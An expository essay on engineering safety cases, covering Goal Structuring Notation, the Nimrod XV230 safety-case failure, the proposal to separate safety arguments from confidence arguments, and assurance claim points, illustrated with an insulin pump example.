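# Safety arguments, confidence arguments and assurance deficits

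## Safety cases and how their arguments are drawn

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The people responsible for a hazardous system prepare one before the system goes into use and revise it as the system changes. They write it for whoever must decide whether to let the system run, such as a regulator or a customer. Engineers have written safety cases for decades in nuclear power, offshore oil, rail and defence, and developers of AI systems have begun to write them too.

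In Britain, safety cases developed as an alternative to detailed rules. Before the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, workplace law was mostly a patchwork of industry-specific regulations, added after accidents and prescribing particular fixes, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The Act set goals and let whoever ran the workplace decide how to meet them, and safety cases became a common way to show that the chosen methods were good enough. Nuclear sites had needed safety cases since 1965. The 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, led to regulations that required them offshore. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, discusses Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash of the same year in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003). He writes that safety standards existed and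 nobody had been wholly ignorant of the dangers, but the designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had thought those dangers through.

### What the definition asks for

The British military still uses the definition of a safety case in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4. A safety case consists of "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which together must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system "is safe for a given application in a given environment".

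Under the standard, a system is "safe" when someone has demonstrated that its risks are tolerable or better, that it meets any fixed safety rules, and that its risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing them further would take resources grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The application and environment named in the definition matter just as much, because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting. Kelly illustrates this by inviting the reader to argue for the safety of a house brick.

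The definition also makes the argument and the evidence separate requirements. Kelly had reviewed safety cases that contained hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) but almost no explanation of how these related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. Under this definition, a document that lacks either the argument or the evidence is not a safety case, even if its title is "the Safety Case".

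Under the 2007 standard, the contractor who builds the system writes the safety case on behalf of a "Duty Holder", the ministry official responsible for managing the system's safety. A committee of interested parties reviews the work, and the ministry may also have an independent auditor review it. The contractor and the Duty Holder must then agree that the evidence is sufficient, both for each risk and for the system as a whole. If they cannot, they negotiate under an independent arbiter. The ministry's current guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), explains what it means to sign a safety case report, which summarises the case at a given date. To "agree" the report is to accept it as a fair picture of the situation, to "endorse" it is to confirm that it meets policy and good practice, and to "authorise" it is to take responsibility. Under the guidance, reviewers should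 keep trying to refute the case for as long as the system is in service, and a safety case may conclude that the system is not safe enough.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Most early safety cases presented their arguments in prose, often with many cross-references, and two readers could disagree about what the same paragraph claimed. To address this, researchers at York began developing a diagram notation called the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. A volunteer group of users under the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains its definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

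A small example shows nearly all of the notation. It comes from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, a 2011 paper by Hawkins, Kelly and two other engineers at York and the University of Virginia. The paper also proposed splitting safety arguments in two.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "System is acceptably safe to operate"; "Hazard 1 mitigated"; "Hazard 2 mitigated" |
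| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | "Argument over all hazards" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Evidence about H1" |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes what a claim or strategy refers to | "Hazard list" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "All hazards are completely and correctly identified" |
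| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy | None |

The claim that the system is acceptably safe is at the top. The strategy below it is to argue over all hazards. Attached to the side are the hazard list, which identifies the hazards, and the assumption that the list is complete and correct. The strategy leads to two goals, one for each hazard. A single item of evidence supports the claim about hazard 1. The claim about hazard 2 leads to a further strategy, "argument over diverse evidence", and then to two smaller claims, each of which would have its own evidence in a finished drawing. (A hollow diamond under a box marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed.) A justification could be added beside either strategy, such as a note that the industry's own standard permits this way of arguing.

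Two kinds of arrow join the shapes. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by" and runs from a claim down to whatever supports it. An arrow with a hollow head means "in the context of" and runs to a context, assumption or justification. Arrows may not form loops, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

Drawing the solid arrows asserts that the system is acceptably safe if both hazards are under control. SCSC itself points out that the notation records this assertion but does not make it true. The Ministry of Defence's guidance on the technique, ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, also warns that a poorly made diagram can look more rigorous than it is, because reviewers find it easier to check what is on the page than to notice what is missing. The small example has this weakness. If the system had a third hazard that nobody had thought of, the drawing would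 look the same, and the only sign of trouble would be the oval marked A.

### Steps that prove and steps that persuade

In a deductive step, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Hawkins and colleagues' longer example, an insulin pump, contains a step that is close to deductive. The argument divides the pump's infusions into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not, and as long as the definitions are sound, every infusion must be one or the other.

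In an inductive step, if the premises are probably true, then the conclusion is probably true. ASEMS describes an inductive argument as firmly based on its evidence but extrapolating beyond it. The guidance ranks deductive arguments above inductive ones, and both above arguments that depend on expert testimony or customary practice.

Safety cases can mix deductive and inductive steps, but Hawkins and colleagues observe that the inductive ones typically dominate. They do so because a safety case makes a claim about how a system will behave in the future, in the hands of real operators, using only records of the past and a model of the design. For example, the step from two mitigated hazards to a safe system would be deductive if the hazard list were certainly complete and if two risks that are acceptable separately were always acceptable together. Engineers can give good reasons to believe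 that both conditions hold for a given system, but they can very rarely prove it.

### How test results can mislead

The same trouble appears at the bottom of the diagram, where a claim is linked to its evidence. Suppose hazard 1 is an industrial press closing on an operator's hand, and the evidence is a report that the press's control software passed all of its thousand tests. Hawkins and colleagues list at least six ways such a report can fall short of the claim it supports.

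The tests may omit a situation that the safety requirement covers. If the requirement covers a guard that opens while the press is moving, and no test case opens the guard then, a thousand passed tests provide no evidence about that situation. Coverage can be low even when the test cases are well chosen, so that parts of the program never run during testing. The test oracle, such as a table of expected values or a second program, is used to judge whether an output is correct. If the oracle contains a mistake, it can pass software that behaves wrongly.

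Other failures are more mundane. The testers may depart from the procedure, or test an older version of the software than the one the factory installs. Someone may also corrupt the results between collecting and analysing them, for example by merging two files. The test report may not reveal any of these problems. For example, it could look the same whichever version was tested.

The Ministry of Defence guards against such flaws by requiring diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. The small example has two separate evidence claims under hazard 2 for this reason. However, diversity helps only to the extent that the items are independent. If the testers and the analysts both worked from the same mistaken requirement, their results will agree but both will be wrong.

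### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage, most likely after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, which he did in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

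The aircraft had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review's figures, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. In the Review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

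BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was marked as both. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately kept the scale of these gaps from its customer at the handover meetings in 2004. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

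All this reflected a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is a weak inductive argument. By 2006 the aircraft had aged, the manufacturer had fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment about twenty years into its service, and the air force had been flying it harder since the late 1990s. These changes would have been fairly obvious objections if anyone had written the inference down and asked what it depended on.

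The Review also criticised military safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a judge, restated a dozen complaints in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Safety cases were too long and too obscure. They gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and they were written to show that a platform was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe. Outside consultants wrote them with little help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed. He also warned about GSN, having seen drawings yards long that offered "a false comfort in complexity". He considered safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them, but proposed making them shorter, writing them in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases".

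Hawkins and colleagues cite the Review in support of their proposal, noting that Haddon-Cave had highlighted many of the problems they saw in current practice. The Review's complaints about bulk and lost priorities do support the proposal, because a reader who cannot find the main line of an argument is unlikely to find its weak points. But no notation would have made QinetiQ's staff read the reports or BAE Systems disclose what it had left undone.

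On most projects, someone knows where the safety argument is weak. For example, a tester may know that the tests never reached part of the code, or an analyst may know that the hazard list is ten years old. If engineers put all of this into the main diagram, it grows towards the yards-long drawings that Haddon-Cave complained of, but if they leave it out, the people who accept the risk never hear of it. Engineers therefore have to decide whether to record their doubts among the claims about the system or separately. Hawkins and colleagues wanted to collect these gaps in knowledge, which they call assurance deficits, in a second argument linked to the safety argument.

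## The difference between a safety claim and a confidence claim

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "assured safety argument" for a safety argument linked to a confidence argument. Engineers use the safety argument to explain how they control the risk from each hazard, and the confidence argument to explain why anyone should believe the safety argument. For an insulin pump, "the pump cuts off when the dose reaches the limit" belongs in the safety argument, and "the people who tested the cut-off were competent" belongs in the confidence argument. Many statements are harder to place, so the proposal includes a rule for deciding what may enter the safety argument.

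### The admission rule

Everything in the safety argument has to play a direct part in the causal chain that leads to a hazard, meaning the sequence of events that ends in harm. In the pump, a software error might command too large a dose, the motor might deliver it, and the patient's blood sugar might then fall dangerously low. The cut-off has a direct role because it interrupts this sequence.

The rule also requires every claim to be about the system, its parts, or the properties of either. Test reports, design analyses and other products of development may appear only as evidence or context. An engineer may therefore cite a test report to support the claim that the cut-off works, but may not make a claim about the report itself.

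Without this restriction, the causal test would exclude very little. A faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into processor instructions) can put an error into the pump's software, so tracing the causes back far enough leads to the compiler, then to the programmer who chose it, and then to the manager who set the deadline. None of these is part of the pump, so the restriction excludes claims about them from the safety argument.

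Most claims in a confidence argument concern the development process, such as the test plan or the system for tracking versions. Each claim must address a particular inference, context or item of evidence, which is marked in the safety argument with an assurance claim point. A general claim that the company employs good engineers therefore does not belong in the confidence argument.

Suppose two pumps are identical, but an independent team tested one and the designers tested the other. The pumps are equally likely to harm a patient, but a buyer has better reason to trust the independently tested one, so the testers' independence is a matter of confidence. If only one of the pumps had a cut-off, they would not be equally dangerous, so the cut-off is a matter of safety.

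### The case for separation

Hawkins and colleagues start from the premise that engineers in 2011 commonly put claims about the system and claims about the quality of their own work into a single argument. They base this on the many safety cases they had seen, but give no survey or count.

The paper's next premise is that engineers who work this way have only one test for what to include: "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?" Nearly everything about a project does, so it follows without further evidence that they will include almost anything and never know when to stop. Whether engineers use this test is again a matter of experience, and the paper says only that they seem to.

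The third premise is that, as a consequence, arguments grow and ramble, and writers add material "just in case". Necessary steps then go missing in the volume, and reviewers overlook weak ones. Haddon-Cave found the same bulk and lost focus in military safety cases, but he gave a different cause for some of it. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he blamed consultants who, for large fees, "churn out voluminous quantities of Safety Case paperwork", including "outsized GSN charts". Consultants with that incentive could pad two arguments as easily as one.

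McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, draw on their experience at the Norwegian company DNV with assurance cases, which generalise safety cases to any property of a system. They report that assurance cases easily become cluttered in industrial use, and they attribute much of the clutter to engineers who write up work processes, project plans and system models as if these were claims. This is close to the 2011 diagnosis, but they propose leaving such material in its own documents, referring to it from the argument, and writing a justification beside every step. Doing so, they say, "removes the need for a special 'confidence argument'". Agreement that single arguments grow too large is therefore not enough reason to split them in two.

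The last premise, that separate admission tests would prevent the trouble, has the least support. Hawkins and colleagues say their "preliminary experience" showed greater clarity and a smaller core safety argument, but they give no measurements. Moving material into a separate argument would shrink the core anyway. The paper doesn't report whether the two arguments together are shorter than the old one or whether reviewers find more mistakes in them, which would be more informative. Sujan et al. (2016) also mention studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases in general are effective as a tool for regulators.

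### Ten statements about an insulin pump

The insulin pump in Hawkins and colleagues' example has five hazards: too much insulin, too little insulin, electric shock, infection and an allergic reaction to the materials. The table sorts ten statements an engineer might want to make about such a pump.

| Statement | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "An interlock stops the pump at the dose limit" | Safety argument | Interrupts the chain to an overdose |
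| "The pump infuses only what the patient commands" | Safety argument | Describes the pump's behaviour |
| "The casing insulates the patient from the battery" | Safety argument | Describes a part that prevents electric shock |
| "The test team was independent" | Confidence argument | Gives a reason to trust the test report |
| "The compiler is qualified" | Confidence argument | Concerns a tool, not the pump |
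| "The tests ran every branch of the dosing code" | Confidence argument | Concerns the tests |
| "The design document matches the pump as built" | Confidence argument | Concerns a document cited as context |
| "The hazard list is complete" | Confidence argument | Concerns a document cited as context |
| "Stress tests show that the tubing holds" | Both, once reworded | Combines a claim about the tubing with one about the tests |
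| "The pump checks its own readings and sounds an alarm" | Safety argument | Describes a part that can prevent harm, though engineers may also cite it for confidence |

The statement about stress tests contains two claims. "The tubing holds at working pressure" is about the pump and goes into the safety argument, with the test results as evidence. "These tests are good enough to show it" goes into the confidence argument. The two are easy to mix up. One example safety argument by the rule's inventors contains the goal "Stress testing of component demonstrates that defined operating forces can be tolerated", which is partly a claim about testing.

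The claim that the hazard list is complete is harder to classify, because it matters more than almost anything in the safety argument. As the small example in the previous section showed, a missing hazard leaves no gap in the drawing. But two identical pumps are equally dangerous whatever their makers wrote down. An incomplete list undermines the inference from "we have dealt with every hazard on the list" to "the pump is safe", so the claim belongs in the confidence argument. It is no less important there, and it has to meet a higher standard. The small example only assumed that the list was complete. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which develops the 2011 proposal, has a similar drawing in which a confidence argument for the hazard list replaces that assumption.

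Another chapter of the same guidance arranges the argument differently. Its main drawing contains a pointer to the claim that "all system hazards have been identified", and a separate module of "process arguments" supports that claim with a review of past hazards and a fresh analysis of the current system. A reader can see without reading the details that the safety claim depends on the list of hazards being complete. This is arguably a better place for such an important claim, although it breaks the rule that all claims in the main argument must be about the system.

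### A monitor that does two jobs

The pump's self-checks are an even harder case. A patient might alter the pump so that it no longer matches its design document. In their example, Hawkins and colleagues treat this possibility as a gap in knowledge. They argue that the gap is tolerable because they have no reports of patients tampering with pumps, and because the pump's consistency checks would very probably detect any tampering and raise an alarm. They put all of this in the confidence argument, and SCSC kept the self-checks there when it reused the example ten years later.

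But the checks are part of the pump, and an alarm that warns a patient before an overdose interrupts the causal chain. By the admission rule, the claim that the checks work belongs in the safety argument, with its own evidence. Only an inference from that claim belongs in the confidence argument: because the checks would catch an altered pump, it matters less if the design document is wrong about some pumps. Both arguments can refer to the monitor as long as they make different claims about it.

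If the monitor logs every dose for a year and finds no errors, the log is evidence that the dosing software works. The safety argument claims that the software works and cites the log as evidence, while the claim that the monitor would have recorded any error belongs in the confidence argument. A monitor that only keeps a log, and never stops the pump or warns anyone, does not reduce risk during the infusion it is recording.

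Engineers who rely on one device in both the safety argument and the confidence argument also risk counting it twice. If the self-checks are the main protection against an overdose and also the reason for tolerating doubts about the design document, a single fault in them weakens both arguments. This is easy to miss when the two uses are on different pages, so an engineer who splits the argument has to look deliberately for shared dependencies.

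Some engineers have adopted the split without fully following the rule. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structure for arguing that automated vehicles are safe. It quotes the requirement of a direct role in the causal chain and distinguishes a risk argument (another name for the safety argument) from a confidence argument. Yet its risk argument includes a "process argument", with claims about staff training, safety policies and the organisation's safety culture. The 2011 rule would exclude these claims because they are not about properties of the vehicle. The paper includes the process argument because it helps to show whether the organisation is capable of building a safe vehicle at all. That is a reason for believing claims about the vehicle, but two identical vehicles from different companies would pose the same risk on the road. However, the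 process argument also covers maintenance and other work after the vehicle enters service, which can change the risk directly.

### Conformance to standards

Engineers often have to show that they followed a standard, but a claim that they did so doesn't fit well in either the safety argument or the confidence argument. It may not concern a hazard or give a reason to believe any particular step in the safety argument. SCSC therefore recommends a risk argument, a confidence argument and a conformance argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) describes this three-way split as partly a response to the Nimrod Review's complaints about box-ticking.

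The criteria for the risk argument match those of 2011, except that the causal chain now leads to "a risk" instead of a hazard, so that the same method can apply to security or availability. Claims in the confidence argument may address only elements of the other two arguments. Engineers do not need to write a confidence argument for every step, and SCSC advises them to focus on steps that are critical, unusual or hard to justify.

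Everything in the conformance argument must help to show that the system meets the requirements of a standard or regulation. Its top claim divides into one claim for each requirement, whereas a safety argument would have one for each hazard. The conformance argument must not contain direct claims that the risk is low enough. Where a requirement overlaps with the other arguments, the engineer refers to them instead of repeating the material. For example, a standard may require a protective feature that the risk argument already covers. It may also require certain development techniques for a given integrity level (a grade, set according to risk, that fixes how rigorous the work must be), which the confidence argument covers.

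SCSC says that showing conformance is "never, in itself, sufficient" for a compelling case. One reason is that standards need interpretation, so two companies could both conform to the same standard and still have done quite different things. A standard may contain only a broad goal or leave options open on purpose, and developers may apply it in an industry it wasn't written for. They may also satisfy the wording but miss the intent.

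A standard covers only part of what makes a system safe. DO-178C, for example, is the main set of guidelines for software in airliners. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument implicit in it and finds that this argument ultimately relies on a separate safety process and on the requirements for the wider system. If those requirements are wrong, developers can follow the guidelines faithfully and still produce software that meets its requirements but does the wrong thing. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) reports that investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, but none to faulty software.

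The same record shows that conformance can be good evidence. Rushby calls modern airliners extraordinarily safe, and decades of experience support the guidelines for their software. But he cautions that standards codify what worked on earlier systems, so a good record is weaker evidence about new kinds of system with new hazards. Inferring safety from conformance is therefore doubtful where the technology is new. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) nevertheless includes a "guideline-based argument" among its argument types, in which a developer shows that an AI system complies with a recognised framework and infers that the risk is acceptable.

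Loba and colleagues would divide conformance further, into voluntary adherence to standards and compulsory compliance with law. Automated vehicles have no agreed list of standards, so a manufacturer must first justify the ones it selects. It must also translate the law into engineering requirements, though few courts have yet ruled on what the law means for such vehicles. If a law requires a standard, adherence to that standard moves from the first category to the second.

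### Systems in operation

The 2011 proposal was mostly about systems as designed. But a pump or an aircraft stays safe only if people use and maintain it as the designers expected, and design engineers often record this as an assumption or a loose reference to "standard operating procedures". Fenn and colleagues propose a separate operational argument for use and maintenance. Designers mark each place in the risk argument that depends on operation, and the operational argument must cover all of those places and nothing else. The people who run the system can then read the part that concerns them without working through the design.

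One of their examples is the evacuation chute on an airliner door. The chute deploys whenever someone opens the door, unless the crew have first switched the door to manual, as they must at the end of every normal flight. The claim that the chute deploys in an emergency rests on design evidence, which needs a confidence argument. The claim also depends on maintenance, so the operational argument covers the servicing schedule, independent approval of any work on the chute and a review of the maintenance logs before each flight. The claim that the crew switch the doors to manual rests on a procedure, so its operational argument covers crew training, rehearsals and a second person's check on every flight.

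For the insulin pump, the operational argument shows that patients use it in the "routine" way the designers intended. In hospital, the evidence is written procedures and audits of whether staff follow them. At home, it is training and regular check-ups, every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every twelve months for established ones. The hazard list needs a confidence argument to show that it was complete enough at design time, and an operational argument to show that someone will notice new hazards as they arise.

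An operational claim can concern both safety and confidence. Fenn and colleagues describe the second person's check of the aircraft door as a source of additional confidence, but that person may also catch a door that a colleague forgot and so prevent an injury, which makes the check a safety measure by the causal test. The separate argument is useful mainly because it shows who must keep each claim true after the designers hand over the system.

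Acfield and Weaver, whom Fenn and colleagues cite, doubted that operators need a safety case and preferred bow-tie diagrams, which show the barriers between a hazard's causes and its consequences. Fenn and colleagues reply that people who look only at barriers lose sight of how each one contributes to safety, and so cannot judge what happens when one weakens. They had not yet tested their own method with designers or operators, and they left open how to find a single failure that would defeat several operational safeguards at once.

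### Whether a safety argument must be about hazards

Rushby agrees with moving confidence claims out of the main argument, but he would attach them only to evidence. He calls the instruction to focus the safety argument on hazards "rather too specific", because there are other ways to argue that a system is safe. An engineer can organize the argument by the system's components, its configurations, the environments it will operate in or its modes of operation. For an aircraft system, the modes might be in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two.

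Holloway and Graydon found a real argument of this kind in DO-178C. It proceeds by refinement, from the claim that the high-level software requirements correctly develop the system requirements to the claim that the finished code satisfies the high-level requirements. For automated vehicles, Loba and colleagues want statistical evidence about overall performance as well as an argument over particular scenarios. A claim that a fleet had injured fewer people per million kilometres than an agreed threshold would plainly be about the safety of the system, but it has no place in the causal chain to any one hazard. If engineers applied the 2011 rule literally, they would have to leave this claim out of the safety argument, which would be absurd.

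Rushby is right about the wording of the rule, but the separation can be made without reference to hazards, because it depends on the distinction between claims about the system and claims about how people know those claims are true. The DO-178C reconstruction is not divided by hazard, but it has a separate branch for "justified confidence", which covers planning, verification, version control and quality assurance. Hawkins and colleagues also said that their method would work for security or reliability.

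Hazards are hard to leave out of an argument altogether, though. The argument in DO-178C can omit them only because it relies on a separate safety process, where other engineers look for them. An argument over components has a similar problem. SCSC warns that separate arguments for two components may not hold when combined if one component can interfere with the other, for instance by using up computing resources that both need. The engineer then needs a further claim that no such interference occurs, and has to think about what could go wrong to support it.

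The focus on hazards also gave engineers a practical stopping point in 2011. Part of the complaint about single arguments was that nobody knew when to stop adding to them. If the list of hazards is good, an engineer can stop once the argument deals with every item on it. An engineer who argues in some other way needs another stopping point. Requiring every claim to be about the system doesn't provide one, because there is no limit to the true claims an engineer can make about a system such as a pump.

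## Assurance claim points, where the two arguments are joined

An engineer who moves doubts into a separate confidence argument must still show which part of the safety argument each doubt concerns. Hawkins and colleagues do this with assurance claim points (ACPs), which are small black rectangles on the arrows of a GSN diagram. Each ACP has a name, such as ACP1, and its own confidence argument. A reviewer who doubts a step can therefore find the reasons for believing it without searching the rest of the document.

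The rectangles are on the arrows because every arrow commits the engineer to something that isn't written in any box. A box may contain the claim that hazard 1 is under control, but only the arrow above it represents the commitment that controlling this hazard helps make the system safe. Hawkins and colleagues call these commitments assertions. There are three kinds, depending on whether the arrow leads to supporting claims, context or evidence.

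### Inferences, context and solutions

An engineer who supports a claim with other claims is asserting that the lower claims, if true, are enough to establish the higher one. This is called an *asserted inference*. In the example from the first section, its ACP is on the arrow between "System is acceptably safe to operate" and the strategy of arguing over all hazards. The confidence argument has to explain why controlling hazards 1 and 2 is enough to make the system acceptably safe. It would help to show that the safeguard against one hazard does not make the other worse. More evidence that hazard 1 is under control would not help, because the inference concerns what follows if both hazards are under control.

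An engineer who attaches context to a claim or strategy asserts that the information is appropriate for that claim or strategy and for everything beneath it. This assertion is called an *asserted context*. One of the paper's examples is a list of the ways a piece of equipment can fail. A list compiled for a valve in a heated factory would not be appropriate for the same valve on an offshore platform, where it can freeze, even if nothing in the list is false. The confidence argument must also show that the list is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, which usually involves examining how people produced it.

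An *asserted solution* is the assertion that an item of evidence is sufficient to support a claim. The engineer must also show here that the evidence is both appropriate and trustworthy. If stress tests support a claim that a component can withstand certain forces, the engineer must show that this type of test could reveal a weakness (appropriateness) and that the testers followed the procedure (trustworthiness).

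Hawkins and colleagues want separate confidence arguments for an inference and for its context, even when both concern the same strategy. For example, showing that a hazard list is complete does not establish that controlling each hazard in turn makes the system safe, or vice versa.

### The insulin pump's claim points

The top claim in the paper's longer example is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The strategy is to argue over the five credible hazards, with one claim for each. Three items of context accompany the top claim, and the list of hazards accompanies the strategy. This gives five ACPs.

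| ACP | Position | What the author has to justify | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Arrow from the top claim to the strategy | Controlling the credible hazards makes the pump adequately safe | Five acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one |
| A1 | Arrow to the design documentation | The documents describe the pump accurately | The real pump differs from its documents |
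| A2 | Arrow to the list of credible hazards | The list is complete and correct | The list omits a hazard |
| A3 | Arrow to the details of patients and environments | The details are accurate | Patients use the pump in an environment nobody considered |
| A4 | Arrow to the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use" | The definitions suit the claim | A hospital uses the pump in a way nobody planned |

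Hawkins and colleagues consider S1 simple to justify because arguing over hazards is a widely accepted strategy in safety engineering. This appeal to customary practice supports the strategy in general, but it does not show that these five risks are acceptable together in this pump.

The next level of the argument deals with excess insulin, which can cause hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). The strategy divides the claim by the pump's three delivery modes: basal infusion, the slow background supply; bolus infusion, larger doses for meals and corrections; and priming, which fills the tubing before use. ACP.S2 marks the inference that dealing with excess insulin in every mode is enough to control the hazard. ACP.A5 marks the statement that there are only three modes. If the manufacturer had left a test routine in the software that could also run the motor, the inference would still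 be reasonable but the list of modes would be wrong.

The argument then divides bolus infusions into commanded and uncommanded. Commanded infusions "occur at times and in amounts requested by the patient", and uncommanded infusions are any other insulin the pump delivers. This division is the nearly deductive step from the first section, so the inference at ACP.S3 hardly needs defending.

The two definitions have their own ACPs, A6 and A7, which are harder to justify. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and an attacker might use the connection to order a dose. The definition, read literally, makes this dose uncommanded because the patient did not request it. But the pump has received what looks like a valid command, so an engineer who thinks in terms of the software's inputs might call the dose commanded.

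This disagreement could leave a gap. Suppose the engineers responsible for commanded infusions study patients' mistakes, such as entering the wrong dose, while those responsible for uncommanded infusions study faults, such as a motor that fails to stop. Each group could assume that the other was dealing with attacks. The two claims would still logically cover every infusion, but nobody would have examined an infusion caused by an attack.

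### What GSN Version 3 standardised

ACPs became part of the notation's official definition ten years after the proposal, in Version 3 of the standard that SCSC maintains. The symbol is now a solid square with a unique identifier. The confidence argument can be a paragraph of text, a goal in the same diagram or a goal in a separate module. If it is in a separate module, the identifier includes the module's name, as in "ACP1[Confidence]".

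The standard treats an inference as indivisible. If a claim depends on two lower claims, a single ACP above the strategy covers all of the support. SCSC advises against putting an ACP on one of the arrows below the strategy because its meaning would be ambiguous. For example, an ACP above "Hazard 2 mitigated" might indicate doubt about whether that claim is relevant, or about whether the two claims together are enough. Similarly, when several items of evidence support one claim, one ACP covers them all.

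The main change from 2011 is that engineers can put an ACP on an element as well as on the arrow that leads to it. In the original proposal, one ACP on the arrow to a document covered both appropriateness and trustworthiness. SCSC separates them because appropriateness depends on how the document relates to the claim, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the document itself. Separating them can save work when engineers cite a document twice. If a report on the pump's battery supports one claim about electric shock and another about loss of power, they need to show only once that the testers worked carefully, but they must still show that the report suits each claim.

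The redrawn pump in the standard has nine ACPs, one for the strategy and two for each item of context. SCSC's guidance from three months later has seven, with only one each for the definitions and the patient details. The standard treats citing the wrong version of the design document as a problem of trustworthiness, while the guidance treats it as a problem of appropriateness. The guidance is more convincing here, since a document can be free of flaws and still be the wrong version.

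It is also unclear which elements may have an ACP. The standard mentions only elements that refer to an artefact, such as a document or a set of test results. The slides that introduced the changes, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), include assumptions and justifications as well.

### Claims about claims in a shared data format

Many software tools store safety cases as data as well as drawings. The common format for exchanging this data is the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM) from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body that sets software standards. SACM is closely related to GSN because the same people helped develop both. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) is by people who describe themselves as both the principal contributors to SACM and the originators of GSN.

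In SACM, claims are assertions, and so are the links between claims and the links to context and evidence. An engineer can attach a "metaclaim" to any assertion to make a claim about it. OMG's example is a claim about confidence in the assertion. A metaclaim about an inference therefore serves the same purpose as an ACP on the arrow.

*A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM*, by Selviandro, Hawkins and Habli, explains that engineers can also record the status of a link. They can declare it assumed, defeated by other evidence, in need of further support, or "axiomatic", which means it needs no further argument. They could reasonably declare the step from commanded and uncommanded infusions to all infusions axiomatic, but they would still have to defend the definitions.

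SACM has no equally direct counterpart to an ACP on an element. In version 2.3 of the format, a metaclaim has to be about an assertion, and a reference to a document is not an assertion. An engineer can therefore attach a metaclaim to the link between a test report and a claim, but not to the reference to the report. Changes proposed in a marked-up OMG draft would remove this restriction by allowing a claim to have any element of the case as its "subject". The published translation from GSN into SACM, in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), does not cover ACPs because it is based on Version 2 of GSN, which had none.

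### The overall confidence argument

After writing a confidence argument for each ACP, engineers combine these arguments under a single claim that there is sufficient confidence in the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues divide this claim into three, covering all the inferences, all the context and all the evidence. The combined argument may still be unsatisfactory, even if each argument within it is satisfactory.

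One reason is that engineers often excuse a weakness in one place by pointing to a strength in another. Suppose tests of the pump's dose limit covered only a few temperatures, and the engineers accept this because a mathematical analysis covers the rest. They may also accept the analysis's rough model of the motor because it agreed with the tests. Each decision looks reasonable in its own fragment, but together they leave almost no support for claims about the pump's behaviour at extreme temperatures. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want engineers to justify such trade-offs in the overall argument, where a reviewer can see both decisions.

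Lines of argument that look independent may also share a weakness. The pump's five hazard claims all depend on the description of patients and environments that accompanies the top claim. If that description leaves out young children, engineers might set the dose limit too high, choose a casing that a child can open and test the materials only on adult skin. A reviewer who checked the hazards one at a time might treat these as unrelated mistakes, or miss them all by relying on the same description.

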